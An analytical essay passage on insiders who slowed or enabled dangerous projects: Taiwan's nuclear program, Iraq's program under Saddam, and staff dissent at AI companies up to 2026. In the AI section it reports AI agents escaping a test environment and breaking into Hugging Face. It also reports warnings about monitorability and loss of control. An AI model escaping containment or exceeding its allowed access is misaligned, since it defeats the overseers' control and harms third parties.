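He stopped a purchase, but the program continued without it, which explains why the Institute for Science and International Security has described his influence in opposite ways. Its *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) credits him with helping to stop one of Taiwan's most direct attempts to get the bomb. Its *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of a 2018 book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, says he tried unsuccessfully to slow the program.

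Wu regretted that his advice had no impact on what followed. That judgment is a little too harsh, since the Siemens package would have included a reprocessing plant, and Taiwan was still trying to build a large one twenty years later. However, foreign governments deserve most of the credit for that delay. The Nixon administration vetoed the sale of an American reprocessing plant in 1969, and West Germany stopped another sale in 1973 under American pressure. Washington might well have blocked the Siemens plant too.

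### What Washington already knew

American officials had suspected a weapons program since at least 1966, when a Taiwanese history professor with good contacts in the security bureaucracy told the embassy about Chiang's role. In a paper from about 1971, the embassy judged that Taiwan wanted the ability to build a bomb but had no active plan to do so. Thomas, the embassy's political counsellor, sent the paper to Washington. In 1972 a West German diplomat told the State Department about the reprocessing deal that his country later stopped. By 1974 the CIA thought that Taiwan had a weapon option "clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years.

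In 1976 IAEA inspections raised suspicions that INER had secretly diverted fuel rods for reprocessing. Taiwan promised not to reprocess fuel, but Washington soon doubted the promise. In 1977 the Carter administration made Taiwan shut down the reactor and dismantle the hot lab. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that scientists from Los Alamos scanned every fuel element in the reactor's core. Chiang Ching-kuo complained about the intrusion, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

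Taiwan gave in because it depended on the United States for military support and for most of the enriched uranium in its power reactors. The Taipei Times (2007) reported that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told Carter the crackdown had clearly worked. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) also calls the campaign successful. But in 1978 the embassy concluded that Taiwan was keeping the weapons option open, and the reactor later went back into operation. The pressure had produced a pause, and the 1977 agreement was vague enough for Taiwan to work around.

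### What Chang disclosed

Chang joined the Chungshan Institute as an army captain in about 1967. *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung's 2025 CNN interview, describes how the institute picked him for nuclear training in the United States. Chang said the students all knew they were there to learn skills for weapons work and were excited about it. He returned in 1977 with a doctorate and led INER's development of computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions. He was therefore an Advocate for years before he became a Brake.

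The CIA approached Chang in 1969 or 1970, but he turned it down. He told Cheung that he agreed to talk in 1980, passed a lie-detector test and became a regular informant in 1984. Lo and Chung's *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, which summarises his oral history, dates the contact to 1982. A CIA officer met him every few months in safe houses around Taipei. Chang confirmed or corrected what the agency had heard from others, described new projects and photographed sensitive documents.

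Albright and Stricker write that in 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the chief of the general staff, ordered INER to become able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months. The army believed it could not hold out longer than that against a Chinese attack. In 1987 INER began building a secret reprocessing plant. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), citing the New York Times, reported that Washington had learned of the plant from Chang.

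Chang has given several reasons for cooperating. China's leader Deng Xiaoping had threatened to use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and Chang believed him. Chang also regarded people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait as Chinese and thought nuclear weapons between them made no sense. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster strengthened his conviction. At his book launch, he said he had feared that "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons", according to the Taipei Times (2017). A commentary in the Taipei Times (2017) suggested he might have meant powerful military figures.

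He gave these explanations decades later, when he had good reason to defend his choice. His stated fear of ambitious people is still plausible, because the Reagan administration shared it. Albright and Stricker write that the administration worried that Hau might seize power after the ailing president, Chiang Ching-kuo, died, and that he might then order the production of bombs.

### How Washington used the information

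Chiang Ching-kuo died in January 1988, and the CIA took Chang and his family out of Taiwan that month. According to an article by Farley held by the National Security Archive, American officials thought Chang's information had become so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could identify him. They then confronted the new president, Lee Teng-hui, with evidence that, in Albright's words to Cheung, "Taiwan couldn't deny". Lee signed a memorandum brought by an American official named Dean, according to the advocacy page *Nuclear Weapons in Taiwan*, which draws on Hau's published diary.

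Taiwan permanently closed the research reactor. American specialists dismantled the unfinished reprocessing plant, and about 50 trucks filled it with concrete. The United States also removed heavy water and used fuel. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) lists State Department papers on heavy-water shipments in May and June 1988 and on visits to the Chungshan Institute that October. Most of the shutdown took less than a year, though removing the fuel took longer.

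Chang's disclosure worked largely because the CIA already suspected most of what he told it. The agency could check his reports against earlier intelligence and ask him for the details it lacked. Taiwan had long given civilian explanations when American officials asked questions, but documents from inside INER made those explanations much harder to maintain. Washington could then threaten Taiwan's fuel and military support. It also had people who could enter the plants and confirm that the work had stopped, which a 1976 promise had not achieved.

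Verification worked best for large equipment. Hau suggested in his diary that some scientists might continue "unofficial research" because they would not give up their achievements. Inspectors could hardly rule out such research, but it could not produce a bomb without the reactor and a reprocessing plant.

The recipient of a disclosure also has to want to use its power. Vanunu's disclosure to the British press in 1986 did not end Israel's program, even though Israel had close ties to the United States. In Taiwan's case, Washington had a strong motive to act because it had wanted good relations with China since the early 1970s, and a Taiwanese bomb would have endangered them.

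Chang's method also avoided the main weakness of a refusal, since the institute could not replace an objector it did not know it had.

### How close Taiwan was to a bomb

Taiwan's design work seems to have been well advanced. In 2000 Hau claimed that Taiwan had been able to make nuclear weapons without testing them, because its researchers had simulated explosions on computers. The Taipei Times (2000) reported that this success probably came in the late 1970s or early 1980s. Albright and Stricker add that Taiwan tested high explosives and planned to carry a small weapon in a fighter's modified fuel tank.

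Taiwan's hot lab could produce little plutonium. In 1973 a senior Taiwanese official, Victor Cheng, told the Americans that it would produce about 300 grams a year, and the Taipei Times (1999) reports a later claim of only 15 grams. Even at 300 grams a year, the lab would have needed more than 26 years to produce the 8 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity, and Taiwan dismantled it in 1977.

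The reactor was a much better source. State Department scientists calculated in 1973 that a year at full capacity could yield enough plutonium for a test weapon, if Taiwan could reprocess the fuel. According to a US memo in the National Security Archive, Taiwan had about 2,000 used rods in storage and added about 180 each year. The secret plant would have allowed Taiwan to use them. The blog post *Taiwan’s Covert Nuclear Weapons Program* by xiangyu estimates that the infrastructure would have been complete between 1989 and 1991. That is plausible for a plant begun in 1987, but hard to check.

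Chang's disclosure therefore probably prevented Taiwan from reaching the point where it could build a bomb within months. There is much less reason to think it stopped a bomb that Taiwan was about to build. Farley writes that the government wanted to be able to produce a device quickly but had no specific intent to produce one. Hau's target of three to six months also assumed that the decision to build would come later.

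Washington might have stopped the program without Chang. The two governments had agreed in 1982 to remove the reactor's used fuel, and several State Department papers from 1986 discuss shipping the fuel and converting the reactor. But this effort was slow and expensive, and Taiwan could have separated plutonium from the remaining rods if the secret plant had started before they were all removed. Chang's information probably gained several years and made a complete shutdown possible. This judgement relies heavily on Albright and Stricker, who openly admire Chang. Ordeman (2023), in *Review Essay*, gave their book two stars out of five and found much lacking in its contents.

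### The accusation of betrayal

In March 1988 Taiwan's defence minister announced a warrant for Chang's arrest, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported. The warrant expired in 2000, but Chang has never returned. Alexander Huang, a strategic studies scholar at Tamkang University, told Cheung that he considers Chang a traitor because Taiwan could have used the weapons to bargain with Beijing. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2021) named Chang's defection as one of the reasons Taiwan has no nuclear deterrent.

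Others doubt that Taiwan lost much. Su Tzu-yun, a director at a Taiwanese defence institute, thinks precision missiles can do what the planned nuclear weapons would have done against an invasion. Albright believes a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have ended American support for Taiwan. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows how China would have reacted to a bomb that Taiwan could assemble in a few months.

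The objection that Chang had no right to decide for Taiwan is harder to dismiss. He gave a foreign government, one with interests in Beijing as well as Taipei, the means to overrule his own. But Taiwan's voters had not approved the program either. An authoritarian government had kept it secret from them, so Chang had no safe way to take his objections to the public.

Although Wu had used the official channel, people at the Chungshan Institute called him a national traitor in 1968. But he suffered far less than Chang. He kept his access to the president and could travel freely between Taiwan and the United States.

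## Iraq: scientists under coercion and the speed of a weapons project

Wu Ta-you and Chang Hsien-yi both tried to restrain Taiwan's program. Jacques Hymans thinks scientists more often slow a weapons project unintentionally, because a ruler's threats and interference keep them from working well. He had earlier studied why leaders decide for or against the bomb. In his 2012 book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he asks why some projects then succeed within a few years while others fail after decades. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is his main example of failure.

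### How interference slows a project

A weapons project needs large numbers of scientists, engineers and technicians to solve unfamiliar problems together, carefully and for years. A ruler can order them to try, but he cannot check most of what they do, so the project depends on their professionalism. Hymans thinks managers can support that professionalism by providing ample resources, letting the staff control how they work, and winning their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Even Stalin left his physicists a good deal of professional freedom while they built the Soviet bomb.

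Many later rulers relied on fear and greed instead. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) describes the result as sloth, corruption and endless blame-shifting. Scientists who could lose their jobs or their freedom learn to avoid attention. When progress stalls, the ruler interferes more, which sets the work back further. This can happen even if nobody refuses an order and most of the staff want the project to succeed.

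How a ruler behaves depends largely on the kind of state he runs. Strong institutions stop leaders from interfering at will in what Hymans, following the sociologist Max Weber, calls a legal-rational state. In a neo-patrimonial state, power is personal and even technical decisions become political. Real countries fall somewhere between the two.

### Seventeen projects before and after 1970

Hymans counts only projects that followed a decision to pursue the bomb. He measures each one from that decision until the government conducted its first successful nuclear test, deployed working weapons without a test, or gave up. Most of his dates come from a dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way.

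| Projects begun | Succeeded (years taken) | Abandoned (years spent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 to 1964 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15 | None |
| 1970 to 2001 | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 | Syria 6, South Korea 8, Iraq 9, Brazil 12, Yugoslavia 13, Libya 33 |

Iran, whose project he dates from 1985, was still unresolved when he wrote. All seven early projects succeeded, taking about seven years on average by his estimate. Only three of the ten later projects succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. The 17-year average is fragile because it rests on three countries, one of which, South Africa, took only five years.

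The list is also open to dispute, as Hymans admits. He removed Argentina, which Singh and Way had included, because his own research found no weapons project there. He added Yugoslavia because President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, although little came of it. He kept Brazil as a failure, even though its leaders apparently never approved a weapon. He left out Taiwan because he classes it as a state that only explored the option. Changing these choices would alter the totals but leave the pattern intact. Without Brazil, three of nine later projects succeeded instead of three of ten, and adding Taiwan as a failure would bring the count back to three of ten.

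### Jafar's detention and return

In the mid-1970s, Iraq agreed to buy the Osiraq research reactor from France. Saddam, then vice president, publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. But the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists after 2003, called the pursuit of a weapons capability "directionless and disorganized", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*.

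Saddam had also imprisoned two of the program's senior scientists. According to the Arms Control Association, he had Hussain al-Shahristani arrested in 1979 over an alleged link to the outlawed Dawa party, and Jafar Dhia Jafar in 1980 for complaining about that arrest. The Washington Times (2000), reviewing a book on the program, reports that the regime imprisoned and tortured al-Shahristani for not cooperating. Both accounts can be true, since the regime may have arrested him for one reason and tortured him for another. If he was tortured for refusing to cooperate, his is the clearest refusal in the Iraqi case, and the program continued without him. Jafar's complaint was about a colleague's imprisonment and doesn't show that he opposed building a bomb.

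On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osiraq reactor before it began operating. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that it would have been a poor source of bomb material. Estimates of how much plutonium it could produce ranged from 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 kilograms (Israel). French technicians and international inspectors would also have been watching.

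Saddam then brought Jafar back to work on a secret weapons project, which Jafar came to lead. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that leaving would reveal Iraq's intentions and that it was better to stay and learn how to deceive the inspectors. This made him an Advocate, though he had just come out of detention and could hardly have felt free to refuse. Hymans thinks the raid also stirred the other scientists' national pride, and that the work went well for a while.

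### Diffusion, magnets and centrifuges

The project now needed to enrich uranium in secret. From 1982 until mid-1987, it tried gaseous diffusion, the method used at Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant. It also worked on electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War. In this method, electrically charged uranium atoms pass through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so it lands apart from the heavier uranium-238. The method takes a lot of space and electricity. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, both efforts occupied large buildings at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, which worried staff who remembered the Israeli raid.

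In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the date. As Braut-Hegghammer (2016) recounts in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, nobody was willing to tell Saddam, and when they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the weapons program.

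Kamel took over in May 1987, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and abruptly shifted the effort from electromagnetic separation to gas centrifuges. Hymans describes him as almost a caricature of a coercive manager. He made scientists compete with one another and repeat work that others had finished. When he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take, Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one year. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush that followed, the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run.

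### What Iraq had achieved by 1991

By August 1990, when Saddam invaded Kuwait, Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more and plans for a thousand. Kamel then launched a crash program to make a bomb from highly enriched reactor fuel that Iraq had bought under safeguards. That autumn he told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of nuclear weapons, which was untrue. When the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Its scientists had also not finished designing the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core or the device that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction.

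Even the program's cost is uncertain. Hymans puts it at $1 billion over ten years, while Reiter writes that the program grew to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

Whether Iraq's project was failing or just unfinished depends on what would have happened without the war. Jafar estimated in 1990 that the centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright thinks Iraq could have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995, and Braut-Hegghammer believes it would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s. Hymans disagrees, because he thinks the staff were by then exhausted, cynical and divided. The program's leaders had already missed the deadline they set in 1985, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But a bomb in 1995 would have taken 13 years from the start date Hymans uses for Iraq, less time than Israel's took. On that timetable, Saddam's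 own war cut short a slow project, which makes Iraq a weaker example of failure through bad management.

### China as the contrast

China was much poorer than Iraq, and Mao Zedong interfered in almost everything. Yet the Chinese project began in 1955, continued through a famine and led to a successful test in 1964. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who managed the work and found ways to protect his scientists and engineers from political interference. The leadership was also divided, and the project made exceptional progress when President Liu Shaoqi's faction, which favoured orderly administration, was dominant, but suffered when Mao's was. Gaurav Kampani, who reviewed the book in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), points out that China's bomb project faced more political interference than Iraq's and still succeeded. Hymans replies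 that a country's institutions create strong tendencies, which an exceptional manager such as Nie can sometimes overcome.

### Other reasons for the delay

Kampani's objection about Iraq itself is harder to answer. From 1981 to 1987 Saddam mostly left the scientists alone, and they made little progress. Kampani blames Jafar, who kept the teams from sharing information and insisted on an unproven device for electromagnetic separation even though a working wartime design existed. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and strong industry. And if Saddam's style of rule ruined complicated projects, it is hard to explain why his missile and chemical weapons programs succeeded.

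Hymans answers that Saddam "always had his fingers around his nuclear scientists' necks" and that political control became suffocating only under Kamel. The first claim is fair, given how Jafar came to the job. But if the worst interference began in 1987, that interference cannot explain why the scientists were already failing to meet their promise that year.

Braut-Hegghammer explains those early years better. She worked from archives and from interviews with scientists and officials, and found that Iraq's scientists mostly managed the program without interference from Saddam. In her account, dictators like Saddam weaken state institutions to protect themselves, and then lack the means to plan, carry out and review a complex project. Iraq's competing agencies blamed each other for delays, and its scientists, who did not always know what they were supposed to do, joked that their field was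 "unclear physics". She thinks the program began to make progress after the reorganisation of 1987, helped by the equipment Kamel bought abroad, which nearly reverses Hymans's verdict on him. Scientists may prefer to remember the project as close to success, but the single working centrifuge of 1990 gives her some support.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both blame weak institutions. Hymans argues that Iraqi scientists mainly lacked freedom, while Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that they also lacked clear instructions and anyone able to check their work.

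Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer, objects that Hymans dismissed rival explanations too quickly, sometimes because of a few contrary cases. One such explanation is foreign export controls. Hymans acknowledged the international effort in an interview with Keck (2012), *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, but he argues that the treaty system became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after projects began to slow down. This gives too little weight to American pressure in the 1970s, which, as Miller noted, was already limiting sensitive exports to Brazil and South Korea, two of Hymans's six failures, and to Pakistan, whose project took 18 years. Iraq fits Hymans's argument better, since it managed to buy centrifuge technology from West Germany and other specialised equipment elsewhere.

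*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the 1981 bombing raid on the Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. In 1991, American bombs mostly missed the nuclear sites, and international inspectors had to destroy what was left after the war.

Fuhrmann also thinks leaders' determination matters more than Hymans allows. The United States, for instance, built its bomb during World War II. Hymans replies that he had already excluded countries that never committed to building a bomb, and that France succeeded quickly even though several of its prime ministers were lukewarm.

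Measurement may be the theory's most serious weakness. On the index of government capacity that Hymans uses as a rough test, the United States scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel, yet its project was the fastest of all. Hymans calls the index very crude and relies mainly on detailed histories and the judgement of country specialists, a method he admits is hard to replicate. This method also risks circular reasoning, because a historian who knows that China succeeded has a reason to look for well-run parts of a badly run state.

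### Foot-dragging or incompetence

Kamel became so frustrated with the delays that he threatened to imprison anyone who caused them on purpose, but he never carried out the threat. Braut-Hegghammer considers this significant because her research shows that the regime had much less control over its experts than outsiders assumed. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone did cause delays on purpose. Kamel may have found no culprit, or he may have been unable to recognise one, since a scientist who could hide incompetence from him could have hidden sabotage just as easily. Kampani notes that political leaders lack the expertise to judge their scientists, and that the secrecy of a weapons program keeps out the people who could do it for them. Perón, for example, had needed other experts to expose Richter.

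Historians have much the same problem, because a missed deadline or a bad choice of method looks the same whatever the motive. A record from the time in which a scientist admitted to holding back would be better evidence, as would proof that he knew a solution and withheld it. Evidence that the same people worked quickly and well on projects they approved of would also help. Claims of sabotage made after a regime has fallen deserve less trust, since by then a scientist has good reason to present failure as resistance.

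The evidence from Iraq points mostly to fear and poor management. Obeidi told Kamel that the centrifuge would take half as long as Obeidi himself expected, whereas someone who wanted to delay would more naturally have asked for extra time. Jafar could in principle have chosen an unproven device to slow the project, but he also advised Saddam on how to deceive inspectors, which would be odd for a man who hoped to fail. Some of the thousands of others may have worked slowly on purpose. In Libya, which also failed to build a bomb, scientists often did not turn up for work, and the government could not easily fire them because it had so few. Even they may have been demoralised rather than opposed to the bomb.

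### When good working conditions help the weapon

If Hymans is even partly right, a government that treats its scientists well is likely to get a bomb sooner. In a lecture reported in the University of Louisville's *Grawemeyer winner says scientists hold key to nuclear weapons success* (2024), he said that respecting scientists' autonomy and not continually pushing them into politics was one of the keys to keeping them motivated. Nie's protection of his staff helped both them and the Chinese bomb project. The protection Castro Madero gave some of CNEA's staff under the dictatorship and the freedom Ramanna's group had in India probably helped their projects too.

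Autonomy makes it safer to object. The American advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb could explain their reasons in a report to the government, whereas Jafar was detained for defending a colleague. But autonomy slows a project only if enough of the scientists want to slow it. Those who support the project, or enjoy solving its problems, will use their autonomy to work faster. Good working conditions are therefore not a Brake in themselves, and a manager who provides them can easily be an Advocate.

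By the same definitions, Kamel's agency was a Brake if Hymans is right about it, even though Kamel badly wanted the bomb. Nobody could recommend his methods as a form of restraint, because he bullied the scientists. Hymans advises foreign governments not to bomb nuclear plants or assassinate scientists, since such attacks can give the staff a reason to work hard for a ruler they would otherwise resent.

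## Dissent among the staff of AI companies

An Iraqi scientist who complained about the regime risked prison, while dissenting researchers at AI developers mostly risk their jobs, their shares and their access to the work. Since 2018 they have petitioned, resigned, testified and talked to reporters about their employers. The companies have sometimes given way, but usually on narrower questions than how fast to build AI.

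### Military contracts at Google and OpenAI

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. They wanted Google to end its involvement and promise never to build technology for warfare. A few resigned. Executives had defended the contract, but in June the company announced that it would not seek a renewal. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Staff pressure is the best explanation for this reversal, since there was no accident or court order that would also have given Google a reason to change course.

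The protest ended Google's role in the program, but the Pentagon continued it with other contractors, including Palantir. The pledge lasted until February 2025, when Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them with national security.

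A similar dispute broke out in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own companies to refuse too. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement in March. OpenAI said the agreement kept comparable limits, and it soon tightened the wording on surveillance. By then customers were angry too, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the change.

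### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

The largest staff revolt at an AI developer was in support of its chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. About 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and OpenAI replaced most of the board.

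The board belonged to a nonprofit that was supposed to be able to overrule the company's commercial interests, so the staff had helped defeat one of the few formal checks on OpenAI. This doesn't show that they were indifferent to safety, because the board had told them very little about its reasons, and even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter. But several of the people most worried about AI risk apparently did not sign, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever. Leike did call on the board to resign.

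The threat worked because almost all the staff made it and had somewhere else to go. No later protest at an AI developer has had both advantages.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

According to Transformer, eight people known for their concern about safety had recently left OpenAI as of May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling for computing power, although the company had promised it 20 percent of the total. OpenAI closed the team that week and spread its work across other groups.

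These departures drew attention to what OpenAI asked of people who left. Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity so that he could speak freely. Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. A few former employees, with help from a reporter, had quickly changed a company policy, but one that had little to do with which models OpenAI built and would have been embarrassing to defend in public.

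Kokotajlo then helped to organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared on 4 June 2024. The Hill counted 13 signers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous. They asked AI developers for four commitments:

1. To make no agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks.
2. To set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
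3. To support a culture of open criticism.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Her statement, printed in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024), did not address the four commitments.

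That September, William Saunders, another signer, testified to a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let employees bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. According to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, he asked Congress to require testing and protect whistleblowers.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

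On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the main AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

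The employees' open letter asked for tools that could later be used to slow AI development. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the signers did not call for a slower pace now. He thinks this wording, and avoiding words such as "pause", let people with very different views sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives examples of these views. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

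A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list saved by akrolsmir (2026) on the first day shows who signed.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |
| Total | 1,134 |

Nearly a quarter of the signers were anonymous. The named signers included a recruiter and an account executive as well as researchers, so the total is higher than the number of technical staff who signed. The count kept growing, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later reported 1,324 signers.

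It is doubtful whether the letter counts as dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also supported it publicly. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic told CNN it was "glad to see broad agreement" and that OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work. An employee who signed was therefore mostly agreeing with management. The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace was widespread, but it doesn't show much about how many people would defy an employer.

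The signers had also addressed a government, which could ignore them. According to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, the United States had dismissed calls for global governance of AI by October. By then, President Trump had signed an agreement with the companies on voluntary steps, largely leaving them to police themselves.

### Coxon's resignation and the New York hearing

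Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, had signed the July letter. In September he resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity* reports that his post drew more than 125 million views. He wanted the companies to coordinate and thought they might even need to pause improving their models temporarily.

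Other AI company staff had already left that year before Coxon did, and Axios (2026) described a group of departures and public warnings in February. Coxon attracted far more attention. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

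Coxon offered an informed opinion more than new facts, which makes him a credible witness to what his colleagues believed but gives a regulator little to investigate. He told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) presents their statements as following his warnings, and they did come later. But Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and Altman had talked in July about pacing development. Coxon may have affected when the executives spoke and how many people listened, but he can't have given them the idea.

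On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council alongside Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Coxon said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, possibly leading to extinction. Kokotajlo asked the companies to be more open and to slow down. Asked to weigh safety against competition with China, Turner said the companies were racing to build an adversary of their own.

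The council also questioned the companies under oath. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reports that Meta had agreed to come, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the four representatives to give a number for the risk of catastrophe, none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that even a 1 percent risk would be unacceptable, and that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans could control them.

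The council was considering bills to protect whistleblowers and to pay them part of any fine their company incurred. It was also considering whether to require outside approval for AI systems used in the city. A city has little power over where and how companies train their models, so the testimony probably mattered more because it put executives and critics on the record together.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

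Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had helped expose problems in its models or prepare the company to deal with them. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Wang says she coined the term "pacing," which the July letter made popular.

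Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings about monitorability, meaning how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and catch it misbehaving. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) adds that OpenAI told Balesni he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

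On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent OpenAI's safety committees an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's norms at the time. They asked OpenAI to place outside safety auditors inside the company, as Altman had promised on 12 September; to stop developments that made its models harder to monitor; and to set clear rules for working with outside experts. They also said their abrupt dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

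OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. The full statement is in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

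Both sides may be partly right. Wang acknowledged accidentally opening a sensitive email in an executive's account, through access she had asked the company to remove. Korbak and Balesni acknowledged frequent contact with outsiders, which they considered part of their jobs. OpenAI could have regarded this as a breach, and could also have enforced its rules more strictly against people whose warnings were inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell without the investigation's findings. The company had reportedly fired two other safety researchers in April 2024 for alleged leaks, and Silicon, in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, could not establish what they had allegedly leaked.

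The dismissals could discourage dissent even if they were justified, because the remaining employees don't know what the three did wrong. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Zvi later reported in *AI #197* that the company was allowing some form of embedded evaluators. Altman had already promised this in September, so the letter at most made it harder for OpenAI to back out.

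### Whether objections caused the 2026 pauses

There is no public evidence that staff objections caused any of the 2026 pauses or the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies and reporters explained these decisions by citing incidents and test results.

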